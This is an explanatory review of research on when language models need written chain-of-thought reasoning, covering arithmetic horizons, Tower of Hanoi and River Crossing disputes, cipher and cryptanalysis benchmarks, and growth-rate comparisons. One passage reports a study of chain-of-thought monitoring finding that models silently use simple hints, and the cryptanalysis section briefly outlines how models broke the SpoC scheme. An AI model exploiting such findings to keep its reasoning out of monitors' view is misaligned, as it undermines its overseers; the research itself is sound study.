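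Before reasoning models, researchers prompted ordinary chat models to write out steps on almost every kind of question. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers to see where this had helped. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 points on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without.

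The researchers found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Another experiment separated planning a solution from carrying it out. For a maths word problem, a model first wrote its plan as a short Python program. It then either gave the answer immediately, worked through the program in writing, or had a computer run it. For many models and question sets, the plan alone accounted for less than half of the gain from a chain of thought. Working through the program in writing helped much more, and running it on a computer usually helped most. So these models used the chain of thought mainly to carry out calculations, which a computer could do more reliably.

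These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models tested were much worse than recent ones at answering immediately. But they suggest that any lasting need for written reasoning is likely to be in tasks with many steps to carry out.

### Adding up a longer and longer list

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that consists almost entirely of carrying out steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. The model gets a list of these words and has to add up their numbers. It doesn't have to plan or recall facts, and the researchers can make the task longer by adding words to the list.

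They looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Written reasoning | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | Fewer than 4 words |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | More than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, so the first two rows are the closest to a controlled comparison. Model size made little difference without a chain of thought. Kimi K2 has about 30 times as many parameters as Qwen3 32B, but neither could handle more than six words. Taking the most common of several answers helped only slightly, so extra computation spread across separate attempts was not enough.

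Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is in theory parallelizable, so a lack of layers doesn't obviously explain the models' low scores without a chain of thought. They also note that their results describe current models and might change with training on the task. As with the letters in a shift cipher, the models seem to have needed written steps because of what they had learned.

The long lists with a chain depend on very low error rates. If a model gets each step right with probability p, never corrects a mistake, and makes errors independently, then the number of steps it can do with an overall success rate of s is

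H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing 693. On the same assumptions, GPT-5's result of 2,176 words corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase how long a task a model can do in writing.

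Larger models do carry out written steps more reliably. In another experiment, models received one word at a time and replied with only the running total, which served as a minimal chain of thought. Larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models kept the total correct for longer, although even Qwen3 32B fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

Models also made more mistakes on later additions when the researchers put false totals into the conversation, even though each addition was scored separately from the total before it. Larger models were just as vulnerable. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, and their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier totals.

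The experiment supports the idea that the need moves to harder tasks, because better models could do far more steps when they wrote out their reasoning, while large models that didn't write it out could still do only a handful. But it tested no models from after 2025, and it didn't test GPT-5 with its reasoning off.

### The same puzzle for different models

Newer models can differ widely in how much they need to write out their reasoning on the same task. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, gave recent models several types of small puzzle, each at three levels of difficulty, and measured how much their accuracy fell when they had to answer immediately. Nearly every model solved nearly every puzzle when it could write out its reasoning, so the differences came from how well the models did without it.

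Almost all the models could solve short elimination puzzles without a chain of thought, but GPT-OSS 120B and OLMo3 32B needed one. Most models needed one to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Making the puzzles harder usually had little effect on a model's accuracy without a chain of thought.

The multiplication result is less impressive than it sounds because the puzzle required the remainder after dividing the product by 4, which depends only on the last two digits of each number. To find the remainder for 42,098 × 4,657, a model can reduce 98 to 2 and 57 to 1, then multiply 2 by 1. Longer numbers therefore didn't require a longer calculation, which may explain why accuracy barely changed.

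Dhoot used these puzzles as hints to the answers to other questions. He found that models often use simple hints silently, but rarely use hints they have to solve unless they write out the steps.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known experiment with adjustable puzzles is in *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). It used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

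The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They let each model write up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The results fell into three levels of difficulty:

- On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking did as well or better, and used fewer tokens.
- On medium-sized puzzles, models with thinking did better.
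- On the largest puzzles, both kinds of model failed completely, although thinking had delayed the failure.

The same pattern appeared when both kinds of model had the same total number of tokens, which let the models without thinking make more attempts. This is some evidence that longer written reasoning lets models solve larger puzzles, but doesn't remove the limit on size.

The researchers drew a stronger conclusion, that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities, based partly on two further findings. As puzzles approached the size at which models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi also did not help, although they then only had to follow it.

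The Tower of Hanoi experiment is a poor test of whether a model needs written reasoning. Even with thinking off, a model had to write out every move, and it could read its earlier moves before choosing the next. Seven disks take at least 127 moves, so no model could give the whole answer in one forward pass, whatever its abilities. The experiment therefore compared a list of moves written after a long chain of reasoning with a list written after much less reasoning, or none.

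A Tower of Hanoi test without written reasoning would need a question with a short answer, such as which disk moves on turn 100. Even that question might not require many steps that depend on earlier ones, because a simple rule gives each move of the shortest solution directly from the turn number.

### Objections to the puzzle results

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the failures came mostly from the experiment's design. One objection was that a long solution may not fit in the output. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not 13. Models also sometimes cut their answers short on purpose. In a replication Lawsen cites, one wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

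Another objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that the puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or there are no more than 2k − 1 pairs, where k is the boat's capacity. A three-person boat can therefore take at most five pairs across. The Apple team had tested six or more pairs with a three-person boat and counted the models' answers as failures.

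Shojaee and colleagues removed these impossible puzzles from a revised version of their paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They replied that most models had already failed on smaller ones. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and the eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. In River Crossing, models mostly failed on the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

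Lawsen accepts that the models failed before reaching the output limit, and suggests that they stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. That may explain some incomplete answers, but it doesn't explain wrong moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for a firm result. They evidently knew the method, which is a standard programming exercise, but the computer carried it out. The same division of labour worked best in the tests by Sprague and colleagues. It reduces how much a model has to write, but it doesn't show that the model could do the steps without writing them out.

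### Many small errors

A model can fail on a long puzzle because it makes occasional mistakes. If it gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, it will complete the 127 moves for seven disks about 28% of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks about 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. A steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

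*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation with a variant of the puzzle. The models had to write the first moves of a ten-disk solution, and the disks had random labels so that the models couldn't repeat a memorised answer. Accuracy collapsed again as the number of moves grew, but it followed the curve that the paper's theory predicts when small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that the models had not failed at reasoning.

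This is a good explanation for much of the Tower of Hanoi result, and it fits the finding that giving models the algorithm didn't help. But it doesn't explain why, in tests by Shojaee and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got more than 100 moves right with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Small errors also can't easily explain why models failed at an 11-move river crossing. That puzzle requires searching for a safe sequence, and the researchers suggest that models had seen few examples of it in training.

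When random errors gradually lower a model's accuracy over hundreds of written moves, the model hasn't reached a point where writing stops being useful. It needs to make fewer errors or detect them, and checking its work may require more writing.

### From simple ciphers to real encryption

Cipher decoding is another task that researchers have made harder as models have improved. In April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score on *CipherBank*, at 45.14%. OpenAI's o1 came second with 40.59%, but led on five of the nine ciphers. The hardest was the Vigenère cipher, which uses a keyword to shift different letters by different amounts; o1 scored 7% on it, and no other model reached 2%. Li and colleagues had every model write out its steps, so the results don't show how the models would score without writing out their steps.

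By 2026, models were solving much harder ciphers. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model solved a puzzle that the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart published in 1653. The puzzle is two lines of 32 numbers each, which people had tried without success to match to letters. Claude found that the puzzle came straight after 32 numbered paragraphs. The first number in each line refers to a word in the first paragraph, the second to a word in the second, and so on. The first letters of these words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II.

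Claude used 176,000 tokens over 44 minutes, about 20 times as many tokens as o1-preview used on OpenAI's cipher. Jaff doesn't give a breakdown, so it's unclear how many of these tokens were reasoning. Claude then solved nearly all of a longer puzzle by Urquhart, with 285 numbers that refer to the pages of another book. To do this, it wrote programs to divide the book into pages and check the words, and had a second AI agent look for scans of the original.

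As with o1-preview's cipher, finding the rule was most of the difficulty. Once Claude had the rule, it could look up each letter independently. Jaff did not test the model without written reasoning. A useful test would give the model the rule and the paragraphs and ask for a single letter immediately, but it would not cover the search for the rule.

Breaking modern encryption is harder still. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could break 191 cryptographic schemes, most of them entries in competitions to set US standards. The agents could read each scheme's source code and write and run programs. To succeed, an agent had to submit a program that broke the scheme again with fresh secrets.

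Researchers already knew a practical attack on 49 of the schemes. The five main models tested broke between 65% and 86% of these within two hours per scheme. Some models may have remembered the published attacks, but the models also found new ones. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently broke a scheme called SpoC, which skips a scrambling step when a message is empty. Comparing the results for an empty message and a short one let them recover the scheme's internal state and work backwards to the secret key.

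When the models failed, it was usually in carrying out an attack rather than thinking of one. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes, up from 42. One of them, SIKE, took 8.9 hours. The researchers also tested the other 142 schemes, for which they knew of no practical attack, both at full strength and in weakened versions. On these harder tasks, the model used the extra time to solve 57 that it had failed in two hours. In about 49 of those, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run but needed more time to find a workable method, write and debug its program, or let a long search finish.

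Better models broke more schemes given the same two hours. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the 49, and Sonnet 4.5 broke nine. Sonnet 4.5 often named the right attack but couldn't turn it into working code. The main results include no test without written reasoning. Such a test would be hard to design because an agent has to write something to run a program. Programs also did much of the calculation, so the time an agent took doesn't measure how much reasoning it had to write.

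In the largest reported effort, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found new attacks on Hawk, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES encryption standard (Schneier, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*). According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, which quotes from Anthropic's account, the AES work took three days and one billion output tokens. That is more than 100,000 times the length of o1-preview's cipher transcript. The average rate was almost 4,000 tokens per second, which suggests that many copies of the model worked in parallel and that any single chain of reasoning was much shorter than the total.

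In this cipher work, the most difficult results still come from models that write at length and use tools, but the work can't show how much of that writing was necessary.

### Comparing growth rates

The two abilities also seem to be growing at different speeds. Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon of models with no chain of thought was doubling every nine months. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends his work to 43 benchmarks in different fields. It estimates that GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes and that the horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

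METR measures the same quantity for agents, which can write as much as they need and use tools. In a January 2026 update, METR estimated that agents' time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. The estimate falls to 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024.

| Ability | Doubling time | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| No chain, Greenblatt's maths problems | 9 months | 4-fold |
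| No chain, Redwood's 43 benchmarks | About 12 months | About 3-fold |
| Agents, METR's trend since 2019 | 196 days | About 7-fold |
| Agents, METR's trend since 2023 | 131 days | About 18-fold |
| Agents, METR's trend since 2024 | 89 days | About 70-fold |

If models' ability without written reasoning grows 4-fold in 18 months while agents' ability grows 18-fold, as in METR's trend since 2023, the second grows 4.5-fold relative to the first. Models would still eventually stop needing written reasoning for any particular task. Starting from the 3.5 minutes that Greenblatt estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, three doublings would take 27 months, and a model could then solve half of the problems that take a person 28 minutes, without writing out its reasoning. But by then, agents could do far longer tasks.

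These rates are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ. Greenblatt used short maths problems, while METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering and research. Even modest changes to the tasks can affect the results. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and changed some of the old ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Both trends also rely on estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

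Both sets of results include Opus 4.5, so comparing its two figures at least avoids differences between models. METR put its time horizon as an agent at 320 minutes, about 90 times Greenblatt's figure without a chain of thought. METR's margin of error runs from 170 to 729 minutes, but even 170 minutes is almost 50 times Greenblatt's figure.

Written reasoning is only one source of agents' faster growth. An agent can run programs, save results in files and check its work, and developers have trained newer models to do these things better. A long task may also consist of many short parts that each need little reasoning.

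A fairer comparison would give successive models the same problems with and without a chain of thought, and no tools. The list-adding task could work, but a model might learn to do much of the addition in parallel. Sinha and colleagues propose using tasks that are more inherently sequential. Iterated squaring would be a good choice because it has no known shortcut. However well it was trained, a model answering immediately could do only as many squarings as its layers allow, while a model with a chain could continue until it made a mistake.
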